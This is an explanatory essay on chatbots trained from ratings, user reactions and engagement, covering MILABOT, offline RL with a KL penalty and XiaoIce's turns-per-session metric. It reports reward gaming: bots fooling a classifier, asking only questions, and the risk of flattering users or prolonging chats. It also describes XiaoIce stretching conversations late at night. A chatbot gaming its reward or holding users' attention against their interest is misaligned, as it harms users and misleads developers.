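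In experiments with simulated teachers, the bot's accuracy could also drop sharply between rounds. When it repeatedly answered a batch of questions and then learned only by predicting the teacher's comments, its accuracy over six rounds was 99, 96, 100, 30, 100 and 29 percent. Once it was nearly always right, it received almost no negative comments, so it learned to predict the same comment every time and stopped learning about the answers. Giving positive and negative comments equal weight in training kept accuracy at 97 percent or above. Having the bot give random answers half the time also prevented these drops, though real users would find that hard to tolerate.

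*Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Asghar, Poupart and colleagues, 2016) used human choices in training an open-ended chatbot. The chatbot offered five replies to each message, and a person picked the best or wrote a better one. The chatbot then trained on that reply as if it were the next line in a recorded conversation. This method needed no reward formula, but it wasn't strictly reinforcement learning, because the chatbot imitated the chosen reply instead of maximizing a score. After 200 of these interactions with one trainer, five judges rated the chatbot's replies higher on three of four measures. The test messages were reworded versions of the training messages, so the result doesn't show how well the training carried over to new topics.

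### A classifier as the judge

Li's dissertation describes human rewards as costly and hard to scale, and proposes training a machine to take the human evaluator's place. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) did this with a classifier that learned to tell human replies from the chatbot's. The reward was the classifier's estimated probability that a person had written the reply. The researchers kept retraining the classifier as the chatbot improved, so the chatbot couldn't keep exploiting the same weakness.

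Training was unstable at first. If the chatbot got worse for a while, the classifier could recognize nearly all its replies, so every reply received a low reward and the chatbot had no indication of which replies would be better. The researchers solved this by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human replies. They also found ways to reward parts of a reply. If someone asks for the chatbot's name and it says "I don't know", a single low reward for the whole reply discourages the word "I", although "I am John" would have been a good answer. One solution was to complete each partial reply five times and average the classifier's scores.

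Judges preferred the chatbot trained with the classifier's reward to the mutual-information chatbot by 62 to 18 percent on single replies and by 72 to 10 percent on three-turn conversations. The hand-written reward had produced a similar lead on conversations but almost none on single replies. The two experiments used different test items, but the difference on single replies is large enough to suggest that the classifier provided a better reward.

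However, a chatbot can fool a classifier without writing well. In the researchers' tests, a separate classifier confused the best adversarial chatbot's replies with human ones only 9.8 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. The error rate was 37.2 percent for an ordinary chatbot that picked its words at random according to their probabilities, even though its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether a classifier could tell a chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human lines, and the ordinary chatbot did much worse on this test than the adversarial one. Unlike the 2016 formula, the 2017 reward was learned from data, but the data were film lines and machine-written replies that no person had judged.

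## MILABOT and later chatbots trained on ratings and reactions

The 2016 chatbot learned from a hand-written reward, although its developers wrote that people would ideally supply the rewards. In 2017 Amazon let university researchers try this by connecting its customers to experimental chatbots and asking the customers for ratings.

### The Alexa Prize

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's 2.5-million-dollar competition for university teams. From May 2017, anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and talk to one of 15 chatbots, chosen at random, without being told which one it was. When the conversation ended, Alexa asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and took a rating from 1 to 5. The public's average ratings alone decided two of the three finalists.

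The grand challenge was to keep people talking for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). The 2017 chatbots fell far short, with a median conversation of 1 minute 35 seconds by the end of the semifinals. But people spent more than 40,000 hours talking to them over six months, far more than in any earlier experiment in this field.

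Individual ratings were very noisy. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) reported a standard deviation of 1.5 on the five-point scale and low agreement between users. One person might give a chatbot 5 stars for its humor while another might find it ignorant. Averages were much more reliable. When over a thousand Amazon employees judged the same chatbots, their ranking correlated at 0.93 with the public's, though their ratings were 20 percent lower.

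Ratings like these can be used to rank 15 quite different chatbots, but comparing two versions of the same chatbot this way is slow. When ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer would need about 3,500 rated conversations per version to have a good chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference in the average.

### How MILABOT chose its replies

MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry, combined 22 response models, each of which could propose a reply (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*). Some filled in templates, and one, Evibot, sent questions to Amazon's question-answering service. Others searched Reddit posts or newspaper comments for a suitable line, or generated one with a neural network. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "bye doggie", the remark that two is a good number of rabbits, and the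 fact that male rabbits are called bucks.

Fixed rules determined MILABOT's reply in a few cases, such as questions about its name. Otherwise, the dialogue policy scored every candidate reply, and MILABOT spoke the highest-scoring one. The policy was a neural network that couldn't write replies itself. Its input was 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate, such as whether they shared any words, so it could choose among replies on any topic.

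To train this network, the researchers first paid Mechanical Turk workers to read the last few lines of real conversations and rate four candidate replies to each one, on a scale from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). This produced 199,678 labels.

The workers tended to overrate bland replies that fit any topic. Such a reply is acceptable once but tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it, and the workers judged only a single turn of each conversation. Serban and colleagues therefore lowered some labels by hand, so the training labels reflected their own opinions as well as the workers'. For four response models that mostly produced generic replies, they changed every 5 to a 4, and they took a point off any reply made up entirely of common words such as "it" and "is".

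The network's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the labels on new examples. The network picked "excellent" replies more than twice as often as simple rules did, but about 46 percent of its picks were still "poor" or "very poor", partly because the candidate replies were often bad.

### A reward model for users' ratings

The crowd workers judged single replies, but Serban and colleagues wanted Alexa users to enjoy whole conversations, so they also fitted a reward model to 4,340 user-rated conversations. The model was a linear formula, like a PARADISE function, and its 23 inputs included the predicted crowd label, the length of the conversation and whether the user sounded confused.

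The reward model predicted ratings barely better than guessing the average every time. Its mean squared error on new conversations was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for guessing the average, so it explained only about 3 percent of the variance. ELVIS's formula had explained 39 percent. Amazon did better with about 60,000 conversations and a more flexible model, but the correlation of 0.35 that Venkatesh and colleagues reported means that model explained only 12 percent.

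More data would have helped only up to a point, because much of what determined a rating wasn't in the transcript. Serban and colleagues gave as examples speech recognition errors, the user's age and mood, and whether the user had expected a chatbot that played games. A single misunderstanding at the end could also spoil the rating of an otherwise good conversation.

### Five trained policies

The researchers trained five policies, all starting from the network fitted to crowd labels. One was that network unchanged, and another adjusted it to match the reward model's predictions.

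Two more policies used a policy-gradient method on recorded conversations. For each recorded reply, the method changes the policy's weights in proportion to

[π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)] · r · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the reply MILABOT gave and r is its reward. The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make that reply more likely. The fraction is the reply's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the older policy that produced the recorded conversation. If the new policy is twice as likely to give the reply, the example counts double. This weighting corrects for training on conversations produced by a different policy.

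In one version, each reply's reward r was the user's rating divided by the number of turns, so each reply in a 20-turn conversation rated 4 received 0.2 points. The other version used the reward model's prediction instead of the user's rating. In both, r was zero if the user's next remark was negative, so the two policies also learned from users' reactions.

The last policy learned from simulated conversations. The simulator represented a conversation as one of 60 states, defined by three features: ten kinds of user remark, three kinds of sentiment, and whether the remark was generic. It drew a recorded conversation that matched the current state, let the policy pick a reply, predicted the next state, and drew another recording to match. The topic could change completely between turns because the states didn't include it. The reward was the predicted crowd label, on a scale from −2 to 2.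 The researchers tried discount factors up to 0.5, at which a reward three turns later counts for an eighth as much, so the policy couldn't plan far ahead.

### Live tests with Alexa users

From July 29 to August 6, 2017, MILABOT randomly assigned users to one of the five policies or to a hand-written rule, which used Evibot's reply if there was one and a template program's reply otherwise. Each received about 200 ratings, excluding those from people who had rated MILABOT before. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

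| Source of the reward or scores | Average rating | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written rule) | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 15.9 ± 3.0 |
| Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 17.5 ± 4.0 |
| Crowd labels, adjusted to predicted ratings | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 13.9 ± 2.5 |
| Users' actual ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 18.8 ± 3.6 |
| Predicted ratings | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 17.3 ± 5.8 |
| Crowd labels, in simulated conversations | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 15.1 ± 2.3 |

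The simulator-trained policy came first, and Serban and colleagues reported that its lead was statistically significant. However, it beat the policy trained on actual ratings by only 0.29 points, with an uncertainty of about the same size. Some of its lead was probably luck, since it was the best of six policies.

The team then ran two more tests of these two policies, with about 600 and then 300 ratings for each.

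| Test | Policy trained on actual ratings | Policy trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 6 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |
| August 6 to 15 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 2.92 ± 0.12 |
| August 15 to 21 | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

The lead disappeared. Combining the three tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, puts the policies within about 0.01 points of each other, give or take 0.13. Serban and colleagues thought the audience might have changed, since fewer children would be using Alexa once school started and more users would have tried rival chatbots. That is possible, but chance explains the pattern just as well.

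The tests also provide little evidence that learning from users' ratings helped. In the only test that included the hand-written rule, the policy trained on actual ratings had the same average score as the rule. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018), the team pointed out that this policy's later scores were higher than any other policy's, except the simulator-trained policy's score in the first test. But the audience and the chatbot had changed by then, and the 2017 paper had warned against comparing scores from different periods. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that Amazon reduced this problem in 2018 by sending a few users to the previous year's winner, so that it could compare ratings of old and new chatbots from the same period.

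Estimates from recorded conversations were a poor guide to the live results. Before the tests, the researchers estimated that the policy trained on actual ratings would score 2.45, the simulator-trained policy 2.08, and the policy adjusted to predicted ratings 0.94, below the lowest possible rating. They had cautioned that the method was biased, particularly in favor of the first policy, which they had trained to maximize that estimate.

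Of the two leading policies, the one trained on actual ratings mostly chose safe, generic template replies. The one trained with a simulator more often chose facts, search results and newspaper comments, and its replies contained more nouns and more of the user's own words. A policy that learns from a few thousand noisy ratings may well become cautious, because its training data contain few examples of risky replies that users rated highly.

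Ram and colleagues described MILABOT as having learned from conversation ratings, but only some of its policies did. The policy behind its best-known score, 3.15, got its reward from a model that predicted paid workers' labels. That policy was trained with RLHF by the strict definition, though the workers never talked to the chatbot.

MILABOT's conversations lasted 14 to 19 turns, compared with an average of 11 for all teams and 13 for the finalists. But the finalists had an average rating of 3.31, higher than any MILABOT policy. The finalists were Alana, Alquist and Sounding Board, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020). Alana also used the ratings to train a component that ranked candidate replies, and combined its ranking with one based on hand-designed features.

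### Reading rewards from what users type

Users rate a conversation at most once, but they react to nearly every reply. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues tried to learn from these reactions. They let people chat with various neural chatbots and stored 14,232 exchanges. From the text they computed rewards such as how positive the user's next message was, whether it contained laughter, how much the user wrote, and how long the conversation lasted.

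The researchers trained only on these stored conversations, a method called offline reinforcement learning. This meant they could check a chatbot before the public used it, and users could not teach it to be abusive while it was live. The researchers could also compute a new reward from old conversations without recruiting anyone.

The disadvantage of learning from stored conversations is that the chatbot can't try out its own replies. Its policy chose one word at a time from a vocabulary of about 20,000, and the stored conversations covered a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. Q-learning assigns a value to every possible next word, including words that nobody had used at that point, and then assumes that the chatbot will pick the word with the highest value. If all 20,000 words were equally good and the estimates differed only through random errors, the highest estimate would be about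 four standard deviations too high. A chatbot that learns live would say the word, get a poor reaction and correct the estimate, but an offline one can't. Because each word's value depends on the values of later words, the error also spreads to earlier words.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

The remedy was to penalize the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as, which had learned ordinary language from film dialogue and Reddit. Training maximized

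E[r(τ)] / c − KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(τ) · (log q(τ) − log p(τ))

Here τ is a sequence of words and r(τ) is its reward. The original model gives the sequence probability p(τ), and the chatbot in training gives it probability q(τ). The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every sequence the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger value of the constant c gives the reward less influence. The 2019 experiments used c = 2.

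Applied to single words, the formula replaces the reward for word a in context s with

r(s, a) / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where π is the policy in training. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5. If the original model did too, the last two terms cancel. If the original gave it 0.001, they add up to −6.2, and with c = 2 the word would need 12.4 extra points of reward to make up for it. Strange words therefore become unattractive even if their estimated value is much too high. The last term also discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one word, which helps to keep replies varied.

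As a second safeguard, the researchers computed each estimate of future reward several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and used the lowest result. The estimates vary most where data are scarce, so using the lowest makes the chatbot less likely to produce sentences unlike those in its training data.

Without the penalty, training went badly wrong. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot rewarded partly for asking questions. It asked only questions, made every message as long as possible, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The 2016 chatbot had also ended many replies with questions, but its reward included a term for plausible language.

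### More laughter but lower ratings

According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the trained chatbots' quality ratings were no better than the original model's. The 2020 study repeated the work with 46,061 exchanges and a new test, in which 80 people rated chatbots from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, giving a total between 5 and 35. Each chatbot received 40 sets of ratings.

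| Chatbot | Total rating | Positive reactions from users |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 16.0 ± 1.9 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without the penalty | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 12.2 ± 1.6 | 0.10 |
| A smoother form of Q-learning with the penalty | 11.3 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |

The last column is in standard deviations from the average. The penalty recovered about half of the rating that plain Q-learning had lost, which is good evidence that it worked as intended. The chatbots trained with the penalty drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the original model, but people gave them lower ratings. Their ratings fell furthest below the original's on diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspected that, with so little data, the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

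The researchers also trained a separate chatbot on each of eight rewards, using the penalty every time:

| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.5 ± 2.0 |
| Using the same words as the user | 14.6 ± 2.0 |
| Users' up and down votes | 14.5 ± 2.0 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 14.4 ± 2.3 |
| Laughter from the user | 14.3 ± 2.0 |
| Asking questions | 14.1 ± 2.1 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 12.9 ± 1.8 |
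| Positive sentiment in the chatbot's own messages | 12.1 ± 1.9 |

None of the rewards raised ratings above the original model's 16.0. The reward for avoiding repetition, which isn't a human reaction, came closest. The two lowest totals are probably real losses, but the top six are too close together to rank. Jaques and colleagues concluded that reactions were a better reward than votes, but their quality scores were 2.60 for users' sentiment and 2.53 for votes, each with an uncertainty of about 0.5.

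A chatbot can do well on the reward it is trained on and still get low ratings. In a related comparison, training on a reward for sounding positive made a chatbot's messages more positive than the original model's, and users replied more positively too. But when used alone, this reward produced the lowest total rating of the eight compared.

### Ratings compared with reactions

Reactions are far more plentiful than ratings. MILABOT received 4,340 ratings, one per rated conversation, while a chatbot trained on reactions gets one for nearly every message. Votes should fall between the two in number, but people seldom pressed the vote buttons, even when the researchers encouraged it. The chatbot trained on votes didn't get more votes than the others.

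Ratings are direct, since users are answering a question about the chatbot, but not everyone answers. Serban and colleagues ignored unrated conversations and warned that people who left without rating were probably dissatisfied, so the average is likely too high. A policy could even raise its average by driving unhappy users away before they gave a rating.

The same reaction can mean different things, since people laugh at a chatbot's nonsense as well as its jokes. Jaques and colleagues compared about 30 possible cues with users' votes. Only some of the cues were higher for replies that people had voted up, and conversation length was not one of them.

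Across the 15 chatbots in the Alexa data, the correlation between median conversation duration and average rating was 0.81. Within MILABOT's first test, however, conversations of fewer than five turns had higher ratings than those of five to ten turns under all six policies. Length may therefore help indicate which chatbot people prefer, but little about whether a person enjoyed a particular conversation.

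Developers can raise ratings and reaction-based rewards without improving the conversation much. MILABOT's conversations averaged a rating of 3.17 when it opened with a question about animals, food or films and 2.91 when it opened with news or politics, a gap nearly as large as the one between the best policy and its nearest rivals in the first test. Ram and colleagues found that polishing the user experience took teams the least effort and brought the largest gains. Among reaction-based rewards, those computed from the chatbot's own words are the easiest to exploit, because a chatbot rewarded for asking questions can keep asking them whatever the user does. Rewards for laughter or sentiment depend on the user's response, but a chatbot could still earn them by flattering the user or repeating the same joke.

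### What replaced these systems

Both designs are now obsolete. MILABOT needed 22 response models because no single model could handle every topic, and the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained were recurrent networks that often produced poor replies even before reinforcement learning. The 2019 paper mentioned the transformer, a newer type of neural network, as an emerging alternative. Developers now start with one large transformer that has been trained on vast amounts of text and writes fluent replies on almost any subject. The drift penalty outlasted the recurrent networks, and OpenAI used one in its work on training language models from human preferences.

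Users' reactions remain hard to learn from, even with better language models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took users' follow-up messages from two large collections of real conversations and trained models on the problems users pointed out, such as a need for clarification. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learned from its users, advised developers to skip unclear reactions and to trust a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. It also proposed learning from what people do next, since a polite user may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing.

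## XiaoIce and conversation turns as the measure of success

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014 as a companion that people could message on apps such as WeChat. It later released versions for Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. XiaoIce's makers judged the chatbot mainly by how long people kept talking to it, whereas the Alexa Prize teams competed for users' ratings.

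*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes social chat as a Markov decision process in which the reward is the length of the conversation. However, XiaoIce's makers built most of it without reinforcement learning. Conversation length affected the chatbot mainly through A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on randomly chosen groups of users.

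### An average over months

XiaoIce's makers measured its success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. In their examples, a turn is a message from the user plus XiaoIce's reply. They wanted to maximize "expected" CPS, which they estimated by averaging over conversations with millions of users, typically across one to six months.

Zhou and colleagues argued that averaging CPS over such a long period rules out many ways of gaming the measure. A chatbot can stretch a conversation by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people return to a chatbot that keeps doing this, so CPS and the number of users should both fall in the long run. A weather skill, by contrast, shortens today's conversation by answering quickly, but it may lead people to trust XiaoIce and talk to it more later.

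The argument is partly right. If people return but lose interest, their later sessions get shorter, and a six-month average reflects this better than a one-day average. But people who leave for good have no later sessions, so they stop affecting CPS. In the invented example below, two versions of a chatbot each start with 100 users. Everyone quite likes version A, while version B irritates most people but delights a few.

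| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay | 100, with 10 sessions of 10 turns each | 20, with 10 sessions of 20 turns each |
| Users who leave | 0 | 80, after one session of 5 turns each |
| Total sessions | 1,000 | 280 |
| Total turns | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| Average per session (CPS) | 10 | 15.7 |
| Average per user | 10 | 8 |

Version B has the higher CPS, although it lost 80 percent of its users and had fewer than half as many turns. A longer test would widen its lead, because the remaining enthusiasts would account for a growing share of the sessions. The problem would show up in the number of active users, or in an average that weighted every user equally. XiaoIce's makers did track active users, which probably did more to guard against bland replies than averaging CPS over a long period.

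Zhou and colleagues also did not always average CPS over a long period, and one of the gains they reported came from a two-week test. When XiaoIce could not find a valid reply, it used lines that its editors had written, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" This is very similar to the reply that Zhou and colleagues gave as an example of gaming CPS. However, the use of such a line was a trigger for changing the subject, which should have kept XiaoIce from repeating these lines for long.

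A more serious weakness is that a long average can't distinguish enjoyment from dependence. Someone who talks to XiaoIce for hours every night because they have nobody else raises CPS in each of the six months. The makers' argument deals with replies that bore people, but a chatbot can also hold people's attention in ways that are bad for them.

### The MDP on paper

Zhou and colleagues based their Markov decision process on the options framework, in which one action can be an activity that lasts several turns. A top-level policy picks a skill, such as casual chat, music or ticket booking. The skill's own policy then picks each reply until the activity ends. User responses provide the reward, and the goal is to find the policies and skills that maximize the expected number of conversation turns per session.

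The simplest reward that fits this description is 1 point per turn, the reverse of the 1-point penalty in the restaurant and bus systems. But that would reward only the current session, because the MDP ends when the conversation does. To learn that an irritating reply today prevents a conversation next week, a program would need states and rewards that carry over between sessions. Zhou and colleagues didn't define these, so their formal model leaves out the long-term engagement they wanted to maximize.

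In practice, the top-level policy was a set of triggers. A text message activated Core Chat, XiaoIce's general conversation program, a photograph activated a program for commenting on images, and a request for the weather activated the weather skill. If a classifier detected extreme unhappiness, XiaoIce could start a skill called "Comforting Me For 33 Days", which it did in more than 50 million sessions. When several triggers fired at once, XiaoIce chose among them based on their confidence scores, the context, and priorities the designers set.

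Some triggers were rules and others were learned. The topic manager, for example, used a classifier to decide when to change the subject. The signs included bland messages from the user, such as "OK" or "go on", and replies from XiaoIce that added nothing new. A second program ranked possible new topics by how relevant, fresh and popular they were, whether they suited the user, and how often earlier users had taken them up. The developers trained both programs on 50,000 sessions in which people had labeled the topics.

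Most of the other 230 skills followed hand-written policies and filled in templates. Zhou and colleagues called the MDP a source of "useful design guidelines" and left joint training by reinforcement learning to future work. They thought such training would require a model of what people find intrinsically rewarding in a conversation, which suggests that they did not consider the number of turns an adequate training reward.

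### Grading replies by whether the chat would continue

Core Chat gathered candidate replies from three sources and then ranked them. It retrieved up to 400 from a database of past exchanges and up to 400 sentences from lectures and news articles, and a neural network generated up to 20 more. Seventy percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations.

The ranker was a boosted tree, a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. It scored each candidate on how well it fitted the last message, the whole conversation and XiaoIce's persona. XiaoIce then picked at random among the candidates that scored above a threshold. The makers trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues in which people had graded replies from 0 to 2:

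| Grade | Meaning | Reply to a user with a stomach ache |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant or unsympathetic; likely to end the conversation | Exercise is good for your health |
| 1 | Acceptable; likely to keep it going | Have you been drinking hot water? |
| 2 | Sympathetic and in character; likely to drive it forward | Come and talk to me as a distraction |

These grades brought engagement into the training data. MILABOT's crowd workers had rated whether a reply was appropriate, but XiaoIce's graders also had to consider whether it would prolong the chat. The scale combines sympathy and the ability to keep someone talking into a single grade. The two often go together, but in the stomach-ache example, an invitation to keep chatting gets the top grade and the reply that asks about a remedy gets a 1.

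The graders' predictions of users' behavior were not very accurate. In a test on several thousand recorded dialogues, three judges graded the replies of the full system, with all its sources except the lectures and news. About 23 percent of the replies got a 0. XiaoIce's sessions averaged 23 turns, so only about 4 percent of its replies were the last in a session. If the live chatbot's replies were of similar quality, fewer than one in five of those that would have been graded 0 can have ended a conversation. People evidently put up with many bad replies, so the grades are probably better understood as opinions about quality than as forecasts.

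The same test showed the benefit of combining sources. The average grade was 0.87 when XiaoIce used only retrieved replies, 0.40 when it used only the neural network's, and 1.09 when it could choose from both.

### Image comments and automatic labels

XiaoIce's developers trained its image comments more directly on users' behavior. They used 28 million images, each with six comments graded from 0 to 2. A program assigned the grades of 1 and 2 according to how often users had followed up on the comment in XiaoIce's logs. The comments graded 0 were chosen at random.

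This method can produce millions of labels, and it doesn't depend on a grader's guess about what users will do. When a tourist posed as if propping up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for instance, a comment naming the tower earned a 1 and one offering to help hold it earned a 2. But people also reply to comments that are confusing, rude or wrong, sometimes just to ask what the chatbot meant, and the logs record those replies the same way as replies to a good joke.

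Zhou and colleagues compared a prototype of XiaoIce's image commenting with four image-captioning systems, and the prototype came first on all five measures. But the measures scored each system on its similarity to comments with a grade of 2. An accurate caption such as "five men in a house" was bound to score lower, because captioning systems are built to describe images rather than comment on them. An A/B test provides stronger evidence. In that test, image commenting doubled the conversation turns per session (CPS) of conversations that contained images.

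This is the closest XiaoIce came to training on engagement. It wasn't reinforcement learning, because the ranker learned which comments had drawn follow-ups in the past and didn't try out new comments to see what would happen over the rest of the conversation.

### A/B tests as a slow form of optimization

Engineers tested proposed changes on some users and compared CPS and the number of active users with those of the old version. If they keep only the changes that raise a measure, and repeat this for years, the system moves towards higher values of that measure. This is trial and error, like reinforcement learning, except that people choose the changes to try.

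Having engineers improve a chatbot is much slower than training it with reinforcement learning. XiaoIce gained about one new skill a week between July 2014 and July 2018, whereas a program that learns from rewards can adjust its policy after every conversation. The slower process lets people review each change before users see it and reject one that raises conversation-turns per session (CPS) for a bad reason. An engineer would be unlikely to propose a chatbot that only asks questions, which is what one of the chatbots trained by Jaques and colleagues learned to do. But engineers who know their work will be judged by CPS have a reason to look for features that keep people talking.

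Shum and colleagues gave an example of such a feature. When a user asks for the time, XiaoIce has the answer but first makes other remarks to learn more about the user and "extend the conversation". It gives the time at the end and asks whether the user is planning a trip.

XiaoIce's developers did not rely on CPS alone. They thought no single skill was likely to change it much, so they judged skills by how many people used them and how often. They also kept adding skills that finished tasks quickly, which reduced CPS in the short term, because they expected a benefit later. They would have stopped adding these skills if they had followed CPS alone, but they used their own judgment about what users would value.

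The results of their main tests were mixed:

| Change | Length of test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic manager | 1 month | CPS of Core Chat up by 0.5 |
| Neural network and lecture and news sentences as extra sources of replies | 2 weeks | CPS of Core Chat up by 0.5 |
| Image commenting | Not given | CPS doubled in conversations with images |
| Empathy module | 3 months | No significant change in CPS; users on Weibo up from 0.5 to 5.1 million |

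The empathy module detected a user's mood, opinions and intentions and set the tone of the reply. Zhou and colleagues called it the most important feature of the 2018 version, even though it had not changed the length of conversations, which they said they were maximizing. Their judgment is consistent with a broader goal of engagement, in which attracting more users can matter as much as having longer conversations.

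The tenfold growth on Weibo, a Chinese social network, is poor evidence that the module worked. Unlike an A/B test, which compares two groups over the same period, this figure compares the same service before and after, so publicity, other new features or a more prominent place on Weibo could have brought in the new users. To measure the module's effect, the makers would have needed to report how many people in each group were still using XiaoIce after three months.

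### Six generations

Zhou and colleagues reported average CPS for each major version:

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Some of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Answers from the Bing search engine |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images, voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Chat about music and films |
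| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural reply generator, spoken conversation |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy module, control of household devices |

Nearly all the growth in conversation turns per session (CPS) came in the first two years, including a jump from 7 to 19 between the second and third generations. The A/B gains of half a turn are much smaller. Images may explain part of the jump, but XiaoIce also quadrupled its users and opened in Japan in that period, so the later average covers a different group of users. After 2016, CPS stayed at 23. Zhou and colleagues wrote that new household skills lowered CPS while improvements to Core Chat offset the decline, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the yearly averages.

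It is also unclear whose conversations the average describes. Shum and colleagues gave 23 as the average for China, while Zhou and colleagues listed it for all five countries.

"Active users" here meant subscribers, so the user numbers also need care. By May 2018 the makers had collected more than 30 billion exchanges between XiaoIce and its users. That is about 60 exchanges for each of the 500 million subscribers, or fewer than three average sessions in up to four years. Most subscribers can hardly have used XiaoIce, though some people clearly did form lasting relationships with it. In January 2018, Shum and colleagues claimed only "more than 100 million unique users".

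Very different patterns of use can also produce the same average. If 90 percent of sessions last 5 turns and 10 percent last 185, the average is 23. A median would have shown whether a typical session was close to that long, but the makers published only averages and records.

### Did people prefer XiaoIce to other people?

Zhou and colleagues compared XiaoIce's 23 turns with 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the latest Alexa Prize chatbots, and 9 for conversations between people. They described 23 as "significantly higher" than the figures for Alexa and for people, but the four figures may not measure the same thing.

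The average number of turns per session depends on how long a pause has to be before a new session begins. If someone exchanges 8 messages with XiaoIce at breakfast, 7 at lunch and 8 in the evening, that could count as one session of 23 turns or three sessions of about 8. Zhou and colleagues didn't give their rule. People often reply after a delay on messaging apps, so the choice of rule could easily change the average by more than the gap between XiaoIce and Alexa.

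The chatbots also worked under different conditions. Alexa users spoke to a chatbot they had not chosen, through a speech recognizer that often misheard them. XiaoIce's users had subscribed to it and mostly typed. The meaning of a turn changed even within XiaoIce when the chatbot gained "full duplex" speech, which Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot* contrasted with taking turns on a walkie-talkie. If two speakers can interrupt each other, the number of turns can rise without anyone talking longer.

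The comparison with people is the most striking and the hardest to interpret, because it came from the makers' own user study and they did not describe the participants, the topics discussed or whether the participants knew each other. A short conversation between friends isn't necessarily a bad one, since they may have settled what they wanted to discuss.

Either person can also end a human conversation, while XiaoIce was always available. If two people each have the same small chance of leaving after each turn, and their conversations last 9 turns on average, that chance is about 5.7 percent per person. If a partner who never leaves replaces one of them, the average rises to 1/0.057, or between 17 and 18 turns, although the remaining person is no more interested than before. In this simple model, constant availability would account for more than half of the gap between 9 and 23. A chatbot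 could therefore have a much higher CPS than people without being better company.

### Good nights and the 29-hour conversation

XiaoIce's availability mattered most at night. Zhou and colleagues printed a conversation with a woman who said good night after a tiring wait for a train. XiaoIce replied that it wasn't sleepy yet. It soon suggested that they both go to bed, and they said goodbye, but she kept writing. When she said good night again and stressed that she meant it, XiaoIce said it was almost time to say good morning. They then discussed loneliness and her past relationships, and she ended the chat about 25 turns later. Shum and colleagues described what appears to be the same conversation, which began after midnight and lasted 31 minutes.

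The makers presented this as a success because XiaoIce had comforted someone who was lonely after a breakup, and she did say she was glad of its company. But the conversation would also have raised CPS if she had badly needed the sleep, and CPS does not distinguish between the two cases.

XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. The longest with the American version lasted almost 24 hours, and the longest with the Japanese version about 17 hours. The makers checked with the users that they were people, not other chatbots. Shum and colleagues wrote that such long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". But a user who talks for 29 hours misses a night's sleep, so the conversation could just as well be a sign that something was wrong.

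Zhou and colleagues responded to that concern. To protect users' health, they limited each session to 30 minutes, after which the user had to take a short break. They also wrote that XiaoIce could suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long activity at 2 a.m. These measures show that the makers were willing to give up some engagement, but the time limit required them to give up little. At the pace of the Chinese record, about four turns a minute, 30 minutes allows 121 turns, more than five times the average. The limit would have divided the record into about 60 sessions, each still far longer than average.

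### An 18-year-old girl

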